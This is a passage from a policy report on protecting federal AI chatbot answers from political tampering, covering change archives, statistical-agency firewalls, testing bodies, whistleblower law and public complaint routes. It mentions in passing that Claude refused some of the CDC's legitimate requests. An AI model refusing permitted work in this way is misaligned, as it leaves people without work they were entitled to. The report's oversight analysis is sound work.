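Outsiders can also keep their own record, as they already do for federal web pages. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) compares saved versions of pages and describes what changed. EDGI's *Climate of Suppression* (2025), which covers a project that monitors more than 4,000 federal environmental pages, notes that very few policies govern how agencies change their websites and that agencies often rewrite pages without notice.

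EDGI counted 632 important changes to the websites it monitored in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, compared with 371 in the same period of his first, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). The real increase was probably larger, because EDGI had the staff and money to monitor only about 20 percent of the sites it had monitored the first time. Gehrke and Pacenza describe one case in which agencies removed more than 60 pages about ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, around the time EPA proposed to weaken regulation of the gas. EDGI's copies can show what those pages contained, but not who ordered their removal.

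A chatbot's answer is harder to archive than a web page because it usually has no web address of its own, so someone has to ask the question and save the reply. Staff at the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine, have begun writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recording chatbots' replies, according to a CNN profile quoted on Slashdot. *Ask Me Twice* (Graham, 2026) describes a project that puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and saves whole conversations for researchers.

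If the project included America.gov, it could preserve each question and answer with its time and citations, along with the cited page as it appeared that day. It would still not capture hidden instructions, the reasons for them or, often, which model wrote the reply.

Web archives depend on websites allowing them to copy pages. Fortune (2026) reports that 241 sites, including 23 news organizations, block the Internet Archive's crawler, mostly out of concern that AI companies will train on the saved copies. Some news reports about a government chatbot may therefore be hard to find later. The chatbot's operator could also block automated questions, perhaps for a legitimate reason, to save money.

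An outside archive would be most valuable if investigators could compare it with the agency's own record. If the archive showed refusals of the solvent question jumping from 5 to 98 percent on a day with no entry in the agency's record, investigators would know that the agency had missed or hidden a change, or that the vendor had made one without telling the agency.

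## Which separations between politics and facts could carry over to AI?

A public change record would show who altered a chatbot's answer, but only after people had started getting the new one. Separation rules, often called firewalls, try to keep political officials from altering a finding before its release. The strongest ones in the US government protect statistics such as the unemployment rate. Goldman, Barbati-Dajches and Reed suggest extending these protections to other federal science in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

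### How statistical agencies keep officials out

The rules grew out of a dispute over unemployment data. In 1971, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, critics accused the Nixon administration of misusing the data's release to promote its own interpretation. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and OMB issued a directive on how agencies release major economic indicators.

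The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3* (1985) still sets the basic rules. Agencies must announce release dates for the year ahead and may change one only in special, unforeseen circumstances, so nobody can quietly delay an unfavorable figure until after an election. They must announce a change of method at least three monthly reports before it takes effect. The president gets the figures early through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, while anyone else the agency admits under embargo gets them at most 30 minutes early. Other executive branch officials originally had to wait an hour after the release before commenting. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) revised only that last rule, after proposing to cut the wait to 30 minutes.

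Congress put the duties of statistical agencies into law in the Evidence Act of 2018. The agencies must produce relevant and timely information, work accurately, stay objective and keep people's survey answers confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation*.

The Trust Regulation, which the Office of Management and Budget (2024) issued to carry out that law, covers 16 statistical agencies and units. It also places duties on the departments above them, including their press, legal and technology offices. A department must let its statistical agency choose its own methods and publish without clearing the content with outsiders, and it may not alter the agency's statistics when it passes them on. The agency must be able to update its own website without relying on a department official,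 and it can buy its own software if the department's does not meet its needs.

Enforcement is weaker. Inspectors general must review compliance at least every three years, but the first regular reviews can't begin before December 10, 2026, also the deadline for departments to revise conflicting rules. The regulation calls for remedies against a statistical agency that persistently breaks it, but sets no penalty for a department that breaks it persistently. Under the 1985 directive, the head of OIRA, a political appointee, can grant exceptions to the rules on release dates, early access and comments.

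### One jobs report, step by step

The monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, can move financial markets within seconds. The report for December 2025 went through these steps:

1. BLS announced the release time in advance: 8:30 a.m. on Friday, January 9, 2026.
2. Career staff collected answers from employers and households and calculated the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has one political appointee, the commissioner, and that post was vacant.
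3. The acting head, a career deputy, saw the figures once they were final. Commissioners are barely involved in compiling the data, according to Treasury & Risk's *Changes Don't Come Easy to the BLS* (2025).
4. Staff locked up the early copies.
5. On Thursday afternoon White House economic officials received a copy, signed agreements to keep it confidential and wrote a summary for the president.
6. On Friday at 8:30 a.m. BLS released the report to everyone else at once.

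The fifth step failed at 8:20 p.m. on Thursday, when Trump posted a graph from the summary that included the December figures. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters, according to AP's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026). A White House official told CBS News that the disclosure was inadvertent and that the White House was reviewing its procedures. Erica Groshen, who ran BLS from 2013 to 2017, told AP that the law allows fines and jail for early disclosure, but that past offenders had mostly received little punishment.

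The post gave some investors a 12-hour head start, which the embargo exists to prevent. But the figures were accurate, and they were already fixed when Trump saw them. In an interview carried by SDPB (2025), a public broadcaster, Groshen described figures at that stage as "baked in the cake". If Trump had posted a more favorable number, the BLS release would have contradicted him the next morning.

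### The dismissal of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, BLS reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the report. She was in the second year of a four-year term, but the law allows a president to remove a commissioner sooner.

The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) made a different complaint, that BLS under McEntarfer had repeatedly published overly optimistic numbers and revised them later. That criticism is fair, because the 1985 directive tells agencies to correct their methods if revisions keep going in the same direction. But the complaint undercuts the charge of manipulation, because the inflated figures for May and June had made the economy under Trump look better.

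Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, as the next commissioner, then withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. Matsumoto promised that career staff would have to approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it beforehand.

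BLS appears to have kept its published numbers honest. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation and notes that BLS kept publishing bad news, including months of job losses. The best evidence is that, hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, BLS published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. An official would have wanted to change such unwelcome numbers, though they could still be wrong.

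Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did become less complete. BLS lost about a fifth of its staff between 2024 and mid-2026, according to *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Statistical Association. It stopped collecting some of the prices behind the inflation rate, and it has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown kept staff from doing the survey. It was still publishing monthly reports in December 2026, when it released November's figures in its *Employment Situation News Release* (2026).

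Several things probably protected the figures. A commissioner who wanted a false number would have needed help from many career employees, any of whom could have exposed it. Economists compare the jobs report with other data, and a missed release date would have been obvious. Senators also had some influence over who became commissioner. No one can say how much the Trust Regulation added, because nobody is known to have ordered BLS to change a number. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) lowered its rating of the bureau's integrity safeguards to "challenging" after the commissioner's dismissal.

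The regulation protected the Census Bureau less well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned a privacy technique that the bureau had used for decades, which delayed new survey estimates and may reduce what it can publish about small areas, NPR reported. A department can have an honest reason to dislike a privacy technique, since some slightly distort the data, but the regulation leaves the choice of method to the statisticians.

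An administration can also leave the rules in place but remove the staff, and a firewall does not protect data that are never collected. Pierson and colleagues found that the National Center for Education Statistics had shrunk from about 100 employees to 12 and, unlike most of the other agencies, no longer released its products regularly. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy institute critical of the administration, argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that such losses may hide the harm done by cuts to food and health programs.

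### Dividing control over an AI service

The Trust Regulation may already apply to some chatbots. It covers electronic statistical products of any form, so a Labor Department chatbot that attributed a false unemployment rate to BLS would arguably break the ban on altering statistics. America.gov is a harder case because GSA, which runs it, does not oversee BLS. The regulation would not protect the toxicologist's estimate of 30 extra cancers unless she worked for a statistical agency.

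Staff finish a jobs report before any politician sees it. A chatbot writes a new answer for every user, so a firewall has to protect the settings that produce the answers. Political officials could decide what a service is for and which subjects it covers, while career staff controlled the rest. No agency appears to work this way, so the times below are estimates:

| Decision | Who decides | Cost in speed | Who could override it |
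|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and subjects | Political officials, by public notice | Several days before the service drops a subject | The president or Congress |
| Source collection | Career specialists in each subject | Hours to check a new page | Officials who rewrite the source page itself |
| Factual test questions and answers | Career scientists | Weeks at first, then hours for each update | An agency head who reassigns the scientists |
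| A change that leaves tested answers alone | The career manager who releases changes | About an hour of automated testing | An agency head who replaces the manager |
| A change that alters tested answers | The release manager and a career scientist from another office | One to three days | An agency head who replaces either of them |
| An emergency change | Either approver alone, for 48 hours at most | Minutes | An agency head who pressures one approver |

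An appointee could request any change in writing but could not approve it. To get the figure changed from 30 to 3, the appointee would have to persuade both the manager who controls the system prompt and a scientist who knows the assessment. The appointee could still remove workplace cancer from the subjects the service covers, but only by public notice.

The agency would need a definition of "alters", because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model gives the right figure 92 percent of the time, and staff collect 200 answers before a change and 200 after. If the change has no effect, the two rounds will typically differ by about

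√(0.92 × 0.08 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. A rule that required a second approval for any gap of 10 points or more would give a false alarm about once in 4,500 comparisons. With 100 such test questions, that is about one release in 45, which is tolerable.

An official could get around this threshold with a series of small changes, much as Philip Cooney weakened a climate plan a word or two at a time. Three changes that each lower the rate of correct answers by 9 points would take it from 92 to 65 percent without requiring a second approval. Staff should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, which would catch the second change.

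Fixed release dates could carry over too. If the agency installed changes only on Tuesdays at 10 a.m., a change on a Thursday night would stand out. However, an ordinary mistake might stay up for a week. For a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong drug dose, one person could make an emergency change that withheld the answer and linked to the source, but could not insert a new figure. Because withholding an answer can be a form of suppression, the emergency change would expire after 48 hours unless the second approver agreed to it.

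The main objection is that unelected staff would have a veto over elected leaders. Staff can also misjudge the evidence, as with NOAA's worst-case projection for whales. An appointee who disputes a finding should be able to ask for an outside scientific review and publish the disagreement. The veto would cover only what the service presents as the agency's finding, so the appointee could still reject the finding in a speech.

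A more practical weakness is that this design depends on only two people, whereas BLS still had more than 1,800 employees in mid-2026. *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump made about 8,000 career employees in supposedly policy-related jobs much easier to fire. The change has already reached statisticians at OMB, according to Pierson and colleagues. Groshen told Mutikani that the people who produce statistics do not make policy, but feared that the administration would not recognize the difference. An agency head could say that whoever approves a chatbot's answers makes policy, and then quickly replace both approvers. Congress could make that harder by requiring a stated cause for removing either one.

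### Who should test the answers?

Career staff who write the test questions and approve the changes would be checking their own work, so someone else should test the service as well. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the federal AI testing center that evaluated DeepSeek's models and has the technical skill. But CAISI is part of NIST and therefore of the Commerce Department, which dropped its ban on political interference in August 2026. The Trust Regulation does not protect CAISI either, because it is not a statistical agency. Its staff might well report that America.gov had misstated a fact to please the president, but the commerce secretary could withhold the report.

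| Tester | Access to hidden settings | Likely speed | Who could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | If the agency or vendor cooperates | Weeks | The commerce secretary |
| GAO | Broad legal right to agency records | Months | Congress, or a White House office that refuses |
| Inspector general | The agency's own records | Weeks to months | The president, by dismissal |
| National Academies | Whatever the agency provides | Often a year or more | The agency paying for the study |
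| Universities and nonprofits | Usually none | Days | Funders, or an operator who blocks their questions |

GAO is the most independent of the bodies with access to records, because it works for Congress and the president can't fire its head. But it can only recommend changes, and OMB has twice declined its advice on disclosing White House edits. GAO also has trouble getting records from the White House itself. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. It could face the same problem with America.gov, which a White House team built.

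Inspectors general know their agencies better, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Inspectors general can also add to the pressure on the people who produce facts. In September 2025, weeks after Trump attacked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's inspector general opened an investigation into how the bureau collects its data. There were legitimate reasons to investigate, since fewer people were answering the bureau's surveys, but the timing probably added to the pressure on its staff.

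The National Academies are too slow to catch a changed prompt, but they are well suited to settling a disputed answer in the test set. University and nonprofit projects, such as AI Watchman, are fast enough. But they usually can't find out why a model has changed, and some depend on federal grants or money from AI companies.

The most workable arrangement is probably for several universities or nonprofits to test the service continuously, and for GAO to demand the records when the testers find a change that the agency has not explained. CAISI could still help by publishing its methods, which others could use without its permission.

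### Separation on the vendor's side

A contract could let the vendor refuse an instruction to present as fact something that contradicts the agency's own published findings, and bar the agency from punishing the refusal. Without such a term, the agency could probably end the contract lawfully if the vendor refused. Tying the term to published findings would keep the vendor from imposing its own view of the science.

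However, the government would have to agree to limit itself, which GSA did not do in any of its three clauses. The vendor may never see the instruction if the agency writes its own prompts. Even a vendor that sees it may overlook it to avoid losing the customer. The term would also be useless once officials had rewritten the finding.

Another option is to require vendors to sell the government the same model they sell everyone else. Outsiders could then test the model without the agency's permission, and a developer that distorted it to please an official would risk losing other customers. But agencies sometimes need a different version, as the CDC did when Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. If a developer did give in, a false cancer estimate would also reach private users. And the agency would still control the system prompt and the source collection, which are the easiest parts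 to change.

Using more than one supplier would make it easier to replace one that had distorted its model, and harder for an official to get the same distortion from all of them. If two models' answers to the same question were 30 and 3, staff would know to investigate. But matching answers would prove little, since the agency can give both models the same instruction and the same altered page. A second supplier also costs money and can make a change harder to trace, as it did at America.gov. Naming the model beside each answer would solve most of the tracing problem at almost no cost.

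## Could complaint and whistleblower channels protect AI answers?

Even if an agency head replaced everyone who approves changes to a chatbot, an engineer who saw a false instruction could still report it. Federal law protects that engineer fairly well in a government job, less well at a vendor, and very little at a developer with no government contract.

### An engineer at the agency

The main protection for U.S. federal employees is in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*. A Senate committee had heard that employees feared punishment for revealing censorship of research, according to the committee report quoted in Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*. The act therefore has a section on such censorship, defined as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information".

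Suppose a political appointee tells an engineer to make the agency's chatbot give 3 extra cancers for the solvent instead of 30. The instruction fits the definition, which does not depend on whether the false number appears in a report or a chatbot's answer, though no court appears to have applied it to an AI model. But distortion alone is not enough. The engineer must also reasonably believe that it is causing, or will cause, at least one of these:

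- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement or a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

A belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion. The engineer can therefore be wrong and still be protected, but needs more than a hunch.

A broken rule is probably the easiest ground to prove, since an agency's own ban on altering findings may count as a rule. Engineers at the Commerce Department can no longer make that argument because the department dropped its ban in August 2026. Danger is harder to show in the solvent case. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could come and how serious it would be, and these cancers may take decades to appear. Danger would be much easier to show if a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a drug.

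The act protects complaints about lawful policy decisions only if the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the listed wrongs. The agency might call its instruction a policy about which subjects the chatbot covers. That would be plausible if the chatbot declined to give a cancer estimate, but much less plausible if it gave a false one.

The engineer may tell almost anyone, including a reporter, unless a statute specifically forbids releasing the information or it is classified. Telling the boss who gave the order is also protected. Refusing to install the change is riskier, because federal law protects a refusal only if obeying would break a law, rule or regulation.

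### An engineer at the vendor

A different statute, in Title 41 of the U.S. Code (Public Contracts), protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. It has no section on censorship, but it lists similar wrongs. It defines abuse of authority as an "arbitrary and capricious" use of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with successful performance of the contract. That definition fits the solvent case fairly well, because understating workers' cancer risk by a factor of ten is hard to reconcile with an agency's mission to protect them.

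The law protects an AI vendor's engineer when reporting to fewer kinds of recipients than it does a federal employee. The engineer is protected when reporting to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or company staff who handle misconduct. The protection does not cover reports to the press, which Rick Piltz used to expose White House edits to climate reports.

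The company is not allowed to punish the engineer for whistleblowing, even if a government official asks it to, unless the request is a "non-discretionary directive" that the official has authority to give. An official with a contractual right to remove people from a project might therefore be able to use that right against a whistleblower.

An engineer whose company retaliates complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, even if he or she wanted the false number. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without a decision, the engineer can sue the company before a jury, and the court considers the case from the start. The company cannot make employees sign away these rights.

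The statute does not cover work for intelligence agencies. A parallel law, *Contractor employees* in the U.S. Code, covers defense contractors. Coverage is less clear when a developer's model reaches an agency through a reseller, because the developer might argue that it sold the reseller a standard product and was not a subcontractor.

### An engineer with no government contract

A third engineer works for a developer that sells nothing to the government. An official complains publicly about the estimate of 30, and managers quietly order more post-training so that the model gives 3 instead.

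The engineer may have no lawbreaking to report, since no general law forbids a company from training its model to give wrong answers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York's labor law also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

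| Engineer's employer | Protection for reporting a false cancer estimate | Protection for reporting a false 2020 election result | Protection for telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Probably | If it breaks a rule or abuses authority | Yes, for the same reports |
| Vendor | Probably | If it breaks a contract-related rule or abuses authority | No |
| Developer with no contract | Possibly in New York, unlikely in most states | Unlikely | Unlikely |

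The new state AI laws do little to close the gap. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers from AI, but only if the danger is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. A false cancer estimate would not qualify even if it eventually led to hundreds of deaths. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents but has no whistleblower section of its own.

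The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill that Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report problems to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. It covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, with double back pay.

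The third engineer could argue that the false cancer estimate was such a danger. But the engineer would probably not be protected for reporting that the company had changed the model's answer about the 2020 election or inflation. Congress could fix this by also protecting anyone who reports that a company changed factual answers at an official's request or to please an official. Courts would then have to decide only whether the employee reasonably believed this had happened, not whether the answer was true.

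The bill has support but has moved slowly. Twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has jurisdiction over it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September Congress had almost no chance of acting on AI before the midterms. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. If the final defense bill leaves out the protections and the separate bill does not pass before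 this Congress ends in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce his bill.

### Rick Bright's complaint

Rick Bright's case shows how slowly a remedy can come even when a whistleblower has good lawyers and national attention. Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the HHS agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In early 2020 he warned that the related drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine might be unsafe and ineffective against COVID-19.

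Michigan Public (2020) reported that HHS transferred Rick Bright on April 20 to what he called a "less impactful position" at NIH. His last performance review had rated him "outstanding", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigators say whistleblower Rick Bright may have faced retaliation from Trump* (2020). He filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel on May 5.

Three days later his lawyers said the office had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the transfer was retaliation. They told Naylor (2020, *Attorneys*) that it planned to ask HHS to suspend the transfer for 45 days while the office investigated. The office would not confirm this, and HHS strongly disagreed with Bright's allegations. Trump called Bright "a disgruntled employee who's trying to help the Democrats win an election".

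HHS did not give Bright his job back. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employees' appeals and can order an agency to suspend a transfer, had no members at the time. Bright filed an updated complaint accusing HHS leaders of undermining him in his new post, and he left the government that October.

HHS settled in August 2021, 15 months after the complaint and under a new president. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) called the settlement "a good outcome". Neither side disclosed the terms, but Bright's lawyer, Debra Katz, told the journalist Jan Wolfe that Bright would receive back pay and damages. The settlement did not establish that HHS had retaliated.

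The settlement also left open Bright's claims of government wrongdoing, which Katz said were still under investigation, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response*. The Office of Special Counsel handles such claims separately from retaliation complaints. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it sends the claim to the head of the accused agency, who must investigate and report back. FDA had already withdrawn its emergency authorization for both drugs in June 2020, based on the evidence, without waiting for Bright's complaint to be resolved.

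A chatbot could give thousands of people a false number over 15 months. Whistleblower law is designed mainly to compensate the employee, so someone else has to correct the answer.

### The protecting bodies since 2025

Bright's complaint went to the Office of Special Counsel, whose head the president could lawfully remove only for cause. In February 2025 Trump fired the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without giving a cause. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued, and Dellinger dropped the case.

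Trump also removed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board. As a result, from the spring of 2025 until October, the board had too few members to decide appeals. Its administrative judges could still make initial rulings, but an agency that lost could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

The administration argues that the Constitution entitles a president to remove officials who exercise executive power. That is a serious argument, because voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch but cannot vote out a special counsel. Still, an engineer who exposes a false answer ordered by the White House would now be asking for help from an official the White House can dismiss. The vendor's engineer has a similar problem, because Trump dismissed the HHS inspector general, along with others, in January 2025.

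The reclassification of about 8,000 career employees in June 2026 may matter more. Whistleblower law doesn't cover jobs that the government has exempted from normal hiring rules because they involve policymaking. Agencies are supposed to write their own rules against retaliation for these employees, but an employee who distrusts the agency needs someone outside it to enforce them. If an agency reclassified the manager who controls the system prompt and then punished them, the 2012 act might not apply. Health agency staff already had reasons to stay silent, including fear of retaliation, and this change is unlikely to reassure them.

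### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act gives employees a financial reason to report a vendor. A company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the court awards. The act also forbids retaliation against the employee.

If a vendor secretly trains its model to give 3 because the solvent's manufacturer is a major customer, but certifies to the agency that it used reasonable processes to keep answers accurate, that could be a false claim. An ordinary error would not qualify, because the vendor must know the claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. GSA's change from "must be truthful" to "reasonable efforts" also makes a breach harder to prove.

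The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In memo M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to write into contracts that the truth-seeking terms are material to payment. That helps show that they matter, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is not enough by itself. If an agency knew about the false answers and kept paying, a court would probably infer that they did not matter much to the agency.

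An order from the agency would therefore usually defeat the claim, because the vendor could argue that it deceived nobody and delivered what the customer asked for. This defense is weaker if an appointee gave the order by telephone and the contracting officer, normally the only person who can change the contract, never heard about it. It is weaker still if the vendor kept certifying that its answers were accurate.

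The Justice Department can also join a whistleblower's suit and ask the court to dismiss it, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that judges should usually grant the request. An administration that had ordered the false number would have reason to seek dismissal. A whistleblower generally has at least six years to sue and could wait for the next administration, though someone else might file first. The act is therefore useful for deterring vendors from deceiving an agency, but does little to deter them from supplying a false number the agency ordered.

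### A complaint route for the public

Most people who notice a wrong answer will be neither engineers nor employees. M-26-04 requires a reporting process for an agency's own users, but not for the public. The Information Quality Act lets the agency take 120 days and judge its own work. A better route for a service like America.gov could work like this:

1. A button beside each answer opens a form that automatically attaches the question, the answer, its sources, the time and the version of the settings. The user identifies the fact that seems wrong and, if possible, a document that contradicts it. The form does not ask for a name.
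2. Within two working days, staff put the question to the chatbot 50 times and compare the answers with the cited page and the agency's published finding. If a wrong answer could injure someone soon, they withhold it at once.
3. Within ten working days, a career scientist decides whether the answer was wrong, and staff correct any error.
4. The agency publishes the decision, how often the error appeared and what caused it, with a link to the public change record. If it misses the deadline, the software publishes the complaint as overdue and sends it to an outside reviewer.
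5. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the same reviewer.

For instance, if a factory worker reported that the chatbot had answered 3, the staff might find that it gave this answer 47 times out of 50, and that the error began with an instruction installed on March 3. The worker could report the error without knowing that the chatbot had instructions.

The reviewer could be a small office in GAO, which is independent of the president but can only make recommendations. Congress could therefore require the agency head to reply publicly within 30 days. The agency could still refuse to make the correction, but its head, who answers to the president, would have to sign a public explanation.

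The reviewer also needs to look beyond the cited page. If it checked only whether the answer matched the page, it would reject a parent's complaint about an answer that accurately summarized CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism. It should compare the page with archived versions and publicly report whether the agency offered new evidence for the change.

Organized campaigns could flood such a system. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI makes it easier to write fake complaints that all look different.

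The agency can limit the damage by handling all complaints about the same fact as one case. If it receives 30,000 complaints about the solvent estimate, whether from 30,000 people or from one person using an AI model, staff need to test the estimate only once and can send everyone the same decision. The number of complaints should never count as evidence, because a large enough campaign could then change a correct answer about vaccines.

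A campaign that disputed 400 different facts would be harder to handle. Testing each fact 50 times would take 20,000 answers and cost $200 at one cent per answer, but at an hour per fact, one scientist would need ten weeks to review them all. Staff would have to check the answers that could do the most harm first, then those that the most users had received, then a random sample of the rest. They would miss the deadline for some complaints. An agency could also use a flood of complaints as an excuse to ignore an embarrassing one, so it should publish a list of the facts still waiting for review, in the order it plans to check them.
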